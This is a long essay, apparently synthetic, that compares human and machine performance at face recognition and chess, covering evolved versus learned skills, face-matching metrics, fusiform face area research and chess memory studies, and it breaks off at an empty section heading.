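# Evolved perception and learned skill: comparing machines with humans at face recognition and at chess

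## What is the contrast between face recognition and chess?

Researchers have measured people against computers at both face recognition and chess, and computers are better at both. Nearly everyone recognises faces, starting in infancy and without lessons. People learn chess from other people, and most who learn it never get very good. The economist Alex Tabarrok explained this difference by evolution in a December 2022 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Computers are Better at Recognizing Faces than Cyborgs*. He wrote that only a few people play chess well because people did not especially evolve to play it, but that they did evolve to recognise faces and do it "incredibly" well.

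The post is mostly about teams. For some years a person and a computer playing chess together (a "cyborg") could beat a computer playing alone. This was no longer true by about 2020, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, and Tabarrok had come across a study in which people using face recognition software did worse than the software by itself. He introduces that finding with "Even more surprisingly", so he presumably also found it surprising that computers beat people at recognizing faces. He does not call either result alarming. Alarm, unlike surprise, requires some account of what goes wrong next, and he offers none.

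### From surprise to alarm

The missing argument is easy enough to reconstruct, and other writers have defended parts of it. It has four premises:

1. Natural selection shaped human face recognition and did not shape human chess.
2. So humans set a high standard at faces and a low one at chess.
3. So beating humans at faces demands more of a machine than beating them at chess.
4. So a machine's win at faces is stronger evidence of what machines can do, and a greater cause for concern.

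Each "so" in this argument marks an inference that could fail. Someone could accept the evolutionary account and still doubt that it makes people good at the particular face tasks on which machines compete. Or they could accept that people are superb at recognizing faces and doubt that this makes the task hard for a computer. Selection also worked on human running for a very long time, yet few people find a car's top speed more ominous than a pocket calculator. The last premise also combines two conclusions, since a result can be strong evidence of ability without being much of a worry.

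### Evolved skills and culturally learned skills

An evolved skill is one whose development natural selection has shaped, even if it still needs experience to mature. A culturally learned skill is too recent for selection to have favoured it, so people acquire it through teaching and practice. The psychologist David Geary makes nearly the same distinction between what he calls biologically primary and biologically secondary abilities. His *Evolution and education* (2010) classes face processing and spoken language as primary and reading and algebra as secondary.

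A primary ability still develops after birth. On Geary's account, infants start with a rough outline of the ability and a bias to look at faces and listen to voices, which brings them the experience they need to learn to tell one face from another. Children do this without effort or instruction. To learn to read, however, most children need someone to teach them explicitly that words break into sounds and that letters stand for those sounds, and the early stages take deliberate attention.

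The difference comes from how much time evolution has had to shape each ability. In Korbey's interview *David Geary* (2024), Geary estimates that the brain networks for finding one's way around are roughly 500 million years old, that complex language is perhaps 100,000 years old, and that the first signs of formal teaching in reading and numbers date back about 5,000 years. Until recently, only a small part of the population received that teaching. Chess is younger than writing, so the first premise seems right about chess.

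Most skills mix the two kinds, which complicates the contrast. Geary himself holds that people build secondary abilities out of primary ones, a view he restates in *The Evolved Mind and Modern Education* (2024). Reading uses the language system. It also uses an area of visual cortex which, as he told Korbey, handles the details of shapes, objects and faces, and part of which comes to respond to words only after instruction. Chess presumably uses primary abilities too. Geary and his colleagues have proposed that human reasoning evolved under intense social competition, as a way to simulate what other people might do and rehearse a response. Claims of this kind are contested and hard to test, but if this one is right, people evolved to do something that chess relies on heavily, even though they did not evolve to play chess.

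People also use evolved perception for new tasks. A border officer who compares a traveller with a passport photograph is using it for a task that did not exist before photography. Most contests between people and face recognition software involve this kind of task.

Geary's critics think he distinguishes too sharply between abilities that children pick up through play and those that they do not. An essay at ProSocial World says he assumes "a rather clear distinction" between the two. But Geary grants that with enough schooling a person can read almost as fluently as they speak, and claims only that learning to read that well takes far more work.

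The distinction between evolved and learned abilities is often confused with the one between domain-specific and domain-general mechanisms. A domain-specific mechanism handles one kind of input or problem, and a domain-general one handles many. Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The fusiform face area*, defend the view that the brain has domain-specific machinery for faces, against rivals who think that faces engage a general mechanism for telling similar things apart. Whichever view is right, a mechanism can be domain-specific without having evolved for its task. The patch of cortex that responds to written words in a literate adult is fairly specialised, even though humans did not evolve to read.

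### How high a standard do people set?

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended the second premise on Slate Star Codex with an analogy. A child has an expensive gaming computer, but her parents have locked it so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building things from blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks. It works, but it performs only a few operations per second, however fast the computer is. Alexander suggests that brains may play chess in the same way, as powerful hardware built for other purposes that emulates a chess player slowly and badly. If so, beating a human at chess is not much of an achievement for a computer.

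The programmer Jules Jacobs applies the same reasoning to mathematics. In *How good are humans at mathematics?*, he argues that selection for mathematical ability was always weak, so people are poor at it by any absolute standard and machines should surpass them fairly easily. He treats chess as a similar case.

Alexander also gives a counterexample to his own idea. Driving should suit the brain's innate abilities about as well as any task does, since it consists of spotting objects and steering around them. Yet human drivers vary a great deal, and when he wrote, self-driving cars had long been better than the worst drivers but worse than the best. He concluded that people can differ widely even at tasks their brains seem built for. This is hard to reconcile with Tabarrok's explanation of why so few people play chess well, which implies that nearly everyone should do well at evolved skills.

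Faces raise the same difficulty, and it matters which task "recognising a face" refers to. It can mean recognising a known person or face matching, which is deciding whether two images show the same person, usually a stranger. Young and Burton (2018) argue in *Are We Face Experts?* that people are expert at the first task and mostly not at the second. In one matching test, viewers decide whether the person in a target photograph also appears in an array of ten others. They get about 30% of the answers wrong, even though the photographs were all taken on the same day in similar poses and there is no time limit. In another test, people sort 40 photographs into piles, one for each person. The most common answer is nine people, but the correct answer is two.

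According to Young and Burton, people make mistakes with unfamiliar faces because lighting, expression, pose and camera all change how a face looks, and a viewer who does not know the person cannot tell those changes from a change of identity. Scores on a standard face-matching test range from near chance to near perfect, and the same people consistently do well or badly. Humans therefore seem to set a high standard for recognizing people they know, but it is doubtful that they do for strangers, and most comparisons with machines have used strangers' faces.

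The claim that computers are better needs a similar qualification. *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* (Parde, Strehle and colleagues, 2023) reports that a program surpassed people at a matching task that included pairs of identical twins. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious, describing automated face recognition as superior to humans "in some cases". The Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* claims only that AI recognizes faces "as accurately as humans".

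### What the machine does, and how researchers score it

The programs are deep neural networks, layered programs that learn their internal settings from examples. A network for faces is trained on many photos of many people and turns each photo into a long list of numbers. The review *Deep Learning for Computer Vision* describes FaceNet, a Google system in which training adjusts the settings so that the lists for photos of the same person end up close together. To compare two new photos, the program computes a list for each and measures the distance between the lists. A small distance gives a high similarity score.

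Moravec's paradox, the claim that what is easy for humans, such as seeing, is hard for machines, and the reverse, gives some support to the third premise, that faces demand more of a machine. But the methods by which machines beat humans at the two tasks have become more alike. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on rigid calculation. Am I Stronger Yet?'s *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* points out that Stockfish, a leading modern chess program, combines such calculation with neural networks, and attributes the size of its lead over people to the combination.

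The invented scores below show how to judge a face-matching contest. A program rates eight pairs of photographs for similarity, from 0 to 1. Four pairs show the same person twice, and four show two different people.

| Pair | Who is in it | Score | Accept at 0.35 or above | Accept at 0.75 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | same person | 0.9 | correct | correct |
| B | same person | 0.8 | correct | correct |
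| C | different people | 0.7 | false match | correct |
| D | same person | 0.6 | correct | false non-match |
| E | same person | 0.4 | correct | false non-match |
| F | different people | 0.3 | correct | correct |
| G | different people | 0.2 | correct | correct |
| H | different people | 0.1 | correct | correct |

A face recognition program makes a false match when it accepts images of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match when it rejects two images of one person. Testers calculate the false match rate over different-person pairs and the false non-match rate over same-person pairs. With the threshold at 0.35, the program wrongly accepts one of the four different-person pairs, a false match rate of 25%, and makes no false non-matches. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces the false match rate to zero, but the program then rejects two of the four same-person pairs,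 a false non-match rate of 50%. No threshold gets all eight pairs right, so whoever runs the system has to choose which error to tolerate.

The AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well the scores separate same-person pairs from different-person pairs, without fixing a threshold. If every same-person pair is compared with every different-person pair, the AUC is the fraction of comparisons in which the same-person pair has the higher score. Here there are 4 × 4 = 16 comparisons. Pairs A and B score higher than all four different-person pairs, and D and E each score higher than three, all but C, so the AUC is 14/16 = 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

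People can take the same test. Phillips and colleagues show viewers 84 pairs of faces, half of which show the same person twice, for 30 seconds each. Viewers rate each pair from 1 (sure they are the same person) to 5 (sure they are different people). These ratings are used in place of the program's similarity scores, with ties counting as half a win, so each student, professional examiner and network gets an AUC on the same scale.

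A good AUC on 84 pairs doesn't show whether a system is accurate enough for many practical uses. With 42 different-person pairs, the lowest nonzero false match rate the test can measure is 1 in 42, or about 2.4%. Operators often need much lower rates, because many systems compare one photograph with a whole database. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of face recognition software, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test database of about 350,000 people. If each comparison had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, searching that database for someone not in it would return about 35 wrong people.

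### Three meanings of "alarming"

The fourth premise is that a machine's win at face recognition should worry people more than a win at chess, and "worry" could mean at least three things.

It could mean that the win is evidence about what machines will do next. The evolutionary premises fit this meaning, since if computers can already beat people at something that selection worked on for a very long time, then perhaps few human abilities are out of reach. Game victories have had a mixed reputation as this kind of evidence. In 2016, after the program AlphaGo beat a professional at the board game Go, an article in The Conversation asked what such feats mean for genuine machine intelligence and answered "Arguably, not much."

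A mistaken face identification can put someone in jail, a harm that does not follow from a computer finding a better chess move. Police arrested Steve Talley after a series of bank robberies in the United States in 2014. His estranged former wife had mistakenly identified him from security footage, and an FBI facial examiner later made the same mistake. Talley was injured in the arrest, spent almost two months in maximum security detention, lost his job and was homeless for a time, as the face identification researcher David White recounts in UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018). How long ago face recognition evolved has no bearing on how serious this harm was. Because people made the mistake, a more accurate machine might have prevented it. But machines make such mistakes too, and NIST lists wrongful detention among the possible results of a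 false match in live surveillance.

Finally, losing to machines can hurt people's self-regard. Chess is the better test, since players have lived with defeat for decades. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives the best programs ratings above 3600, against a human record of 2882. If those ratings are on the same scale, the standard rating formula would give the record holder less than 2% of the points in a match. Yet he reports that more people than ever play chess and that they still turn out to watch humans play each other. It is hard to say whether losing at face recognition hurts more. That skill is older and closer to ordinary social life, but it has no world championship, and most people have never thought of themselves as competing at it.

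## Is face recognition an evolved, specialised skill?

The argument that machines' success with faces is more alarming than their success at chess depends on the premise that natural selection shaped human face recognition. Defenders of that premise often cite a brain region that responds more to faces than to anything else. But a specialised region can also develop through learning, as the one for written words does. Researchers agree much more about whether the brain has separate machinery for faces than about how that machinery originated.

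### The brain's face area

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun showed faces and common objects to 15 people in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for brain activity. In 12 of the 15, a patch on the underside of the brain responded more strongly to the faces. The patch might have been responding to something faces share with other things, such as human skin, so the researchers tested it again with narrower comparisons. It responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than to houses or hands. They named it the fusiform face area, after the ridge of cortex it sits on. According to *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing*, about half of the subjects had it only in the right hemisphere and the others had it on both sides.

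A scanner pools the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so it can't show whether single cells prefer faces. To study single cells, Doris Tsao and her colleagues used fMRI to find three face-responsive patches in each of two macaques, then put electrodes into the most active patch and recorded from 310 neurons. All but eight responded far more strongly to faces than to fruits, gadgets, bodies or hands, as Science News reported in *Finding a face place in monkeys’ brains*.

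Neither result shows that anyone needs such an area to recognise a face. The evidence for that comes from people with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, which can follow brain damage or be present from birth. Some of them recognise other objects normally. Morris Moscovitch and colleagues ran nineteen experiments on a person with the opposite pattern, who could no longer recognise objects or read normally but had no trouble with faces. *What can individual differences reveal about face processing?* (Yovel, Wilmer and Duchaine, 2014) cites cases of both kinds. The first pattern alone might only mean that faces are the hardest things for human vision to recognise, so that any small fault affects them first, but the two together are hard to explain if a single system does all the recognising.

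Turning faces upside down also makes them much harder to recognise, while most other things become only a little harder. The usual explanation for this "inversion effect" is that people take in an upright face as a whole. In one test of that idea, viewers see the top half of one person's face above the bottom half of another's and have to identify the top. They do worse when the halves line up than when they are offset, presumably because they see the aligned halves as a new face. Alignment makes little or no difference with upside-down faces or ordinary objects. Yovel and colleagues report that people whose performance drops more with inversion also show a larger drop in response in the fusiform face area. They found no such correlation in any other brain area.

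Skill at recognising faces also has little to do with other skills. The review *Face recognition* reports an average correlation with IQ of 0.01. Among 4,475 people, scores on a face memory test shared only 7% of their variation with scores for remembering abstract art, and among 3,003 people they shared 3% with scores for remembering pairs of words. If people used the same mental processes for faces and paintings, those who were good at remembering one should also be good at remembering the other.

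### Faces or practice?

Typical experiments compare faces with objects such as cups and chairs. People identify faces individually, but usually need to know only that a chair is a chair. They have also practised telling faces apart every day of their lives. The psychologists Isabel Gauthier and Michael Tarr argued that these two differences, rather than anything unique to faces, explain the special effects found with faces. Their expertise hypothesis is that the fusiform face area processes any set of similar-looking things that a viewer has learned to tell apart, and that for most people faces are the only such set.

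Some early support came from Diamond and Carey, who found that dog experts had nearly as much trouble with upside-down dogs as with upside-down faces. They proposed that an inversion effect will occur for any category whose members share a basic arrangement of parts but differ in the exact spacing of those parts, if viewers have enough experience to use the spacing. However, *Beyond perceptual expertise* notes that Robbins and McKone later failed to replicate the finding with dog experts.

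Researchers can't randomly assign people to become dog experts, so Gauthier and Tarr trained experts of another kind in the laboratory. They invented 60 creatures called greebles, which all have a body and a few protruding parts in the same basic arrangement, so they differ from one another much as faces do. Volunteers learned the greebles' individual names and their families. Training took several hours and ended when a volunteer could identify a greeble as an individual as fast as by family. Gauthier and Tarr chose this criterion because most people identify a friend's face as fast as they identify it as a face.

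In their 1997 study, the trained volunteers took longer to recognise one part of a greeble if the experimenters had shifted its other parts, but only when the greeble was upright. Untrained volunteers weren't slowed. In a scanning study two years later, Gauthier, Tarr and others reported that training raised the response of the right-hemisphere face area to upright greebles relative to inverted ones. Similar results followed for other kinds of expertise. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* lists cars, birds, cartoon characters and chess among them.

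Elinor McKone, Kanwisher and Bradley Duchaine replied in 2007, in *Can generic expertise explain special processing for faces?* They checked whether the effects that set faces apart also appear when experts look at the objects they know best. People process faces as wholes, but experts mostly didn't process their objects that way. Scans did find some extra activity in the fusiform face area, but it was small compared with the response to faces, and activity also increased in other visual areas. Face blindness was perhaps the most direct test. If it comes from damage to a general system for expertise, a face-blind person should be unable to become a greeble expert. But a man with severe lifelong face blindness learned greebles about as well as anyone else.

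Greebles may have been a poor choice. They have symmetrical bodies with parts in roughly the places where a face has features, and a viewer could easily take them for odd little people. In 2011, Brants, Wagemans and Op de Beeck tested whether the fusiform face area's response to greebles came from training or from this likeness. They scanned eight people before and after ten hours of greeble training. The area already responded differently to upright and inverted greebles before training, and training didn't increase the difference. When asked afterwards, the volunteers confirmed that they had seen the greebles as faces.

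Supporters of the expertise hypothesis can still reply that ten hours of training is very short compared with a lifetime of looking at faces, so its failure to produce face-like expertise is weak evidence about what years of practice would do. Studies of people with years of experience with cars or birds avoid this problem, but car enthusiasts also pay more attention to cars, and attention by itself raises activity in visual cortex.

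A more recent modelling study, *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, suggests that the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. It fitted neural networks to recorded activity from several visual areas, and the network fitted to the fusiform face area was best at identifying faces, yet the title describes all these areas as general filters. An area could apply its filter to everything a person sees and still be far more useful for faces than for anything else. That seems roughly right for ordinary adults. Their face recognition is mostly separate from the rest of their vision, and practice with objects produces at best a weak version of it.

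McKone and her colleagues wrote that evolved mechanisms might support the special processing of faces, a sensitive period in infancy, or both. So even these prominent opponents of the expertise hypothesis did not claim that specialisation proves evolution.

### Twins and heritability

Genes affect how good people are at recognising faces. Wilmer, Germine and colleagues (2010), in *Human face recognition ability is specific and highly heritable*, compared twins on the Cambridge Face Memory Test, in which people learn a few new faces and then pick them out from others. Scores correlated at 0.70 between twins in 164 identical pairs and at 0.29 in 125 fraternal pairs.

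Both kinds of twins usually grow up in one household, but identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If upbringing made families good or bad at faces, fraternal twins would resemble each other about as much as identical ones. A standard formula doubles the gap between the correlations to estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences:

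2 × (0.70 − 0.29) = 0.82

This is too high, since heritability on this model can't exceed the identical-twin correlation of 0.70. The excess may be due to chance, or to genes whose effects don't simply add up. The matching formula for shared upbringing gives 2 × 0.29 − 0.70 = −0.12, which is effectively zero. So genes may account for up to about 70% of the differences in scores. The rest would come from measurement error and from experiences that twins don't share. *Genetic specificity of face recognition*, a study of more than 2,000 twins, reported that the genes involved have almost no influence on other mental abilities.

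Heritability doesn't show that face recognition is an adaptation, because it measures differences between people, whereas an adaptation is something they have in common. Having two eyes is clearly an adaptation, yet its heritability is close to zero because almost everyone has two, and those who don't have usually lost one in an accident. By contrast, twin studies find that reading ability is substantially heritable, though humans didn't evolve to read. Genes that affect language or attention presumably make some people better readers, without having spread for that reason.

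High heritability may even be a slight problem for the evolutionary account, because strong selection tends to remove gene variants that make people worse at something important. In *Face perception*, a review across species, Behrmann and Avidan (2022) put the share of people with lifelong face blindness at 2 to 3%. They list as an open question how this fits with the idea that survival and reproduction depended on recognising faces. One possible answer is that people can also recognise each other by voice, gait and hair, so a bad memory for faces was seldom fatal.

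### Faces that are easy to tell apart

The genome and the body give better evidence of selection than twin correlations do. In 2014 Michael Sheehan and Michael Nachman looked for such evidence in faces themselves, rather than in the people looking at them. They reasoned that being recognisable is often useful, because someone who can't be mistaken for anyone else gets credit for their own favours and avoids blame for other people's thefts. An unusual face would then be an advantage, but less of one as it became common. Selection of this kind maintains many variants, whereas most selection favours one.

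Using body measurements of US Army personnel, Sheehan and Nachman found that facial features vary more than other body parts and are less correlated with one another. Both properties make faces more informative, because a feature that can be predicted from the others adds no information. They also found unusually high genetic diversity in the parts of the genome that other studies had linked to face shape. Behrmann and Avidan note that some of that diversity may be older than our species.

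Not all facial variation needs such an explanation. *Variable paralog expression underlies phenotype variation* notes that even identical twins have somewhat different faces, and suggests that faces may be sensitive to small accidents of development. Selection could also have kept faces varied for other reasons, such as a preference for mates with unusual looks.

Even if Sheehan and Nachman are right, their theory presupposes some skill in the viewers, because a distinctive face is useful only if other people can already tell faces apart. It doesn't show that selection improved that skill. And if human faces evolved to be easy to tell apart, then part of what looks like human skill is a property of the faces, and a computer benefits from it as much as a person does.

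### Wasps, sheep and monkeys

The clearest case of selection for face recognition is the paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus*. Its queens share nests, where recognising individuals matters, while queens of a close relative, *Polistes metricus*, nest alone. Experimenters trained wasps to choose between pairs of images, and *P. fuscatus* learned to tell wasp faces apart faster and more accurately than patterns, caterpillars, or faces with the features rearranged or the antennae removed. *P. metricus* doesn't recognise individuals of its own species, even though the two species are equally good at other visual learning. Behrmann and Avidan add that *P. fuscatus* has unusually varied faces, and eyes with modified facets that help it see small details.

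The animals in this comparison are alike in nearly every way except their social lives, and their skill at recognising faces, their faces and their eyes all differ along with social life. No comparison of this kind exists for humans, because their closest living relatives are all social.

Behrmann and Avidan conclude that the sophistication of a species' face perception depends on its environment and social life rather than its place in the tree of life. Sheep, for instance, can recognise 50 other sheep after two years apart. But Behrmann and Avidan also cite honeybees and archerfish, which can learn to tell human faces apart even though this ability would not have helped their ancestors. General visual learning is evidently enough for some face discrimination, so success on such a task is weak evidence of an evolved skill.

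Land tortoises live alone and get no care from their parents, but they prefer to approach a face-like pattern over the same pattern upside down. Behrmann and Avidan suggest that many animals have a bias towards things with more detail in the upper half, possibly because it once helped them watch for predators overhead. Human newborns, who also turn towards face-like patterns, may have inherited a bias that originally had nothing to do with faces.

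The evidence from monkeys, whose brains resemble ours much more closely, is mixed. *Individuation and holistic processing of faces in rhesus monkeys* reports that they distinguish individuals of their own species and process faces as wholes, much as people do. The title of a study by Parr, Heintz and Pradhan (2008), *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) lack expertise in face processing*, states the opposite. A meta-analysis that Behrmann and Avidan cite found only a small, statistically non-significant inversion effect for faces across non-human primates.

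### Growing up without seeing faces

A more direct way to find out what is inborn is to raise an animal without letting it see faces. Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, did this with infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months. When he showed them photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces to other things and could tell individual faces of both species apart. Each monkey then saw either human or monkey faces for a month. It soon became good at telling apart only the kind it had seen, and had marked difficulty relearning to distinguish the other kind. This suggests that monkeys are born with a broad interest in faces, which experience then narrows.

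Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, ran a similar experiment and scanned the monkeys' brains. Staff wearing welders' masks hand-raised three macaques. The monkeys had toys, moving fur-covered surrogate mothers and several play sessions a day, and they could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. Normally raised macaques have no face patches at birth but develop them over the first five or six months. The face-deprived monkeys, scanned at ages when all four controls had strong face patches, showed weak and inconsistent responses or none.

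The monkeys still had areas for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places, and their hand area was on average larger than in the controls. So the deprivation seems to have affected faces in particular. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review, reports that the monkeys' face areas never became as strong as normal, even when they saw faces later.

The conflict with Sugita is smaller than it seems. He measured behaviour, and a monkey might tell faces apart without a dedicated patch of cortex. The relevant cortex in the face-deprived monkeys did respond to faces, though less than to hands or objects. An experiment on a neural network had a similar result. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every image containing a face from the training set of AlexNet, an image recognition program. The resulting network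 still categorised and distinguished faces without significant deficits, and it developed a group of units that preferred faces, although the group was less specialised than usual.

But the two monkey studies also conflict, because Sugita's monkeys preferred to look at faces and those of Arcaro and colleagues did not. A difference between species may not explain this. Sugita used Japanese macaques, but the review *Face processing in animal models* describes later work in which three-week-old rhesus macaques raised without faces also seemed to have a rough inborn sense of what a face looks like. The 2017 study had only three face-deprived monkeys, so it would be rash to treat either result as final. Arcaro and colleagues also acknowledge that the missing patches might mean either that experience creates face areas or only that it maintains them.

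They also have an explanation for why face areas, if learned, always appear in the same place. A newborn macaque's visual cortex already contains a map of the visual field, with some parts devoted to the centre of gaze and others to the periphery. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces keep activating the central parts of the map, and some of those parts become specialised for them. Scenes fill the periphery, and scene areas develop in peripheral parts of the map. This explanation requires no genetic template of a face. It also accounts for the areas specialised for text and buildings, whose existence Harvard Medical School's *Face Value* describes as a serious problem for the idea that face recognition is inborn.

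People born blind are a problem for this explanation, because they have never looked straight at anything. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* describes brain scans of people born blind as they explored 3D-printed faces and other objects by touch. Their fusiform cortex responded selectively to the faces. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, taught people blind from early life to recognise simple drawings of faces using a device that turns images into sounds. The sounds for faces activated the left fusiform face area more than the sounds for houses and other shapes did.

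So the area can come to prefer faces without any visual experience of them. Blind people do have other experience of faces, such as touching their own, and of the people faces belong to. Something must direct that experience to the same patch of cortex that sighted people use, plausibly the patch's long-range connections to areas that deal with people and social life. If those connections are present from birth, genes determine where the face area develops, but it still needs some kind of experience to develop a preference for faces.

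### How much could genes specify?

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set a limit on what could be inborn by comparing the size of the genome with the size of the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections (synapses), for a total of at least 10¹⁴. A complete wiring diagram would have to specify which neuron each connection leads to. Picking one neuron out of 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so the diagram needs about 37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The exact figures don't matter much, because even if only 1% of the connections had to be right, the genome would still be about 6,000 times too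 small, and it also has to encode the rest of the body.

The genes of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, could in principle specify its brain connection by connection, but a person's genes could not do the same for a human brain. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and a list of its connections would take about 60,000 bits, a small fraction of its genome of 100 million letters.

Zador concluded that much of what people can do need not be learned. Animals do a great deal soon after birth with little or no learning, so he reasoned that genomes must contain compact wiring rules that development applies repeatedly. A rule such as "connect to cells that respond to neighbouring points in the visual field" takes up very little space in the genome and can organise millions of neurons.

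By the same arithmetic, the genome has plenty of room for an inborn face template. A crude picture of two dark eyes above a dark mouth, drawn on a 10 by 10 grid with eight shades of grey, needs 3 bits per square, or 300 bits in total. The genome could hold 20 million such pictures. A preference for faces may need even less information. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes units that respond selectively to faces in networks whose connections are still random, so a layered visual system may get a slight preference for faces from its general structure alone. Arcaro and colleagues doubt that genes specify a template because the visual system seems to wire itself largely through its own activity, not because the genome lacks room.

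The genome can't contain information about the particular people someone will meet. This matters for the comparison with machines because, as Young and Burton showed, people are expert mainly with faces they know. They have to learn each of those faces, including how it changes with age, mood and lighting. Genes can supply a map of the visual field, a bias towards face-like patterns, connections that put a face area in a suitable place, and a strong interest in other people. They probably do supply most of these, which is enough to call face recognition an evolved skill, though much less than a finished ability to recognise people.

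### Networks that separated faces from objects

The adult brain keeps faces very separate from everything else, which may seem surprising if genes supply so little. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, tested whether the task itself could produce this separation. They trained some networks only to identify faces and others only to categorise objects. Each kind did poorly on the other's task, so the two tasks evidently need different features. They then trained a network on both tasks at once, with nothing in its design to keep them apart.

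To see how this network had organised itself, the researchers switched off the units that contributed most to one task and measured the damage to both. Switching off the most important face units badly hurt face identification but had much less effect on object recognition, and switching off the most important object units did the reverse. This resembles the pattern in patients who lose the ability to recognise faces but not objects, or objects but not faces. The early stages of the network served both tasks, and the split appeared in the later ones. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* compares this arrangement to the one in the brain. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees.

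Kanwisher, one of the researchers, has spent much of her career defending the view that the brain has special machinery for faces, but she told MIT News, "We didn’t build anything face-ish into our network." A separate face system can develop without being built in. Other supposed signs of an evolved face system have also appeared in networks. In a 2023 follow-up, networks trained to identify faces showed an inversion effect for faces, and a network trained to tell cars apart showed one for cars, as the expertise hypothesis would predict. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) links even the human habit of seeing faces in clouds and electrical sockets to training on both faces and objects.

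These results remove an argument for an evolved face recognition system, but they don't provide one against it. Specialisation in the adult brain, once seen as a sign of inborn design, now looks like what any good learner would develop if it had to recognise both faces and objects. But natural selection also finds good solutions. Kanwisher's statement that a separate system is "what an optimized solution looks like" leaves open whether evolution did the optimising over millions of years or each infant does it again. Training a network could correspond to either process, or to a mixture of the two.

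The networks also started with an advantage that no infant has. Researchers chose to train them on identity and gave them a very large number of face photographs, each labelled with the right person. A baby has to find faces for itself and has to care whose they are. Natural selection may have acted mainly on what infants look at and want, leaving recognition to be learned.

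## How do people play chess with brains that did not evolve for it?

Chess is only about 1,500 years old, so players have to use abilities that people already had. One of these is calculation, or working out what will happen several moves ahead. When the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared masters with weaker players, he found that mostly good moves came to mind for the masters, while the weaker players spent a lot of time analysing bad ones. He found no large difference in how many moves the two groups considered or how far ahead they looked.

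### What a master sees in five seconds

De Groot also found that masters could look at a position for five seconds and then put nearly every piece back in its place from memory. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with a master, a good club player and a beginner, using middle-game positions of 24 to 26 pieces from games between strong players. The master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon rearranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

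Chase and Simon attributed the master's recall to "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that each take up one place in short-term memory, rather than simply to a better memory. Short-term memory holds only around seven items, but an item can be large if the person already knows it. For example, someone who knows the date of the Battle of Hastings can remember the digits 1066 as one item instead of four. A random board contains few familiar groups, so a master has to remember it almost piece by piece, like everyone else.

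Chase and Simon also had the players copy positions that stayed in view, to find out where one chunk ended and the next began. They assumed that a player took in one chunk per glance. Pieces placed after a single glance usually followed each other within two seconds, and they tended to be neighbours, share a colour or defend one another. Pieces that followed each other within two seconds in the memory test were related in the same ways. Pieces separated by longer pauses were usually little more related than chance would predict. So Chase and Simon treated a two-second pause as the boundary between chunks. By this measure, the master's first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, and the beginner's averaged 2.4. Over three quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings with their defenders, or clusters of pieces of one colour.

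The master recalled more chunks than the beginner, 7.7 per middle-game position against 5.3. If everyone's short-term memory has the same number of places, he should have recalled bigger chunks but not more of them. Chase and Simon suggested that he might have organised chunks into something larger, or worked out where some pieces ought to be. Later researchers developed the first idea into "template theory", in which masters also know whole types of position, with slots for the pieces that vary. In later experiments on computer screens, masters placed much larger chunks and usually no more than three of them, as template theory predicts.

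Chase and Simon tested only one master, and their finding about random boards also turned out to be slightly wrong. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments with random positions. The strongest players recalled more pieces than the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's. But the advantage was small. Players rated 400 points higher, roughly the gap between a good club player and a master, recalled about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a board from a real game.

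This correction supports the theory. A random board has no overall plan to understand, but it will contain a few familiar groups by chance, and masters know more groups (the usual estimate is around 50,000). Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined studies of games, music, programming and other fields and found a similar advantage. The correlation between expertise and recall of random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. *Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess* proposes instead that experts deliberately search a random board for groupings, such as three pawns that happen to form a diagonal. Both explanations could be true, and neither requires masters to have better memories in general. Gobet and Simon cite a 1927 study in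 which top masters did better than other people on tests with chess material but no better on tests without it.

### Borrowed brain circuits

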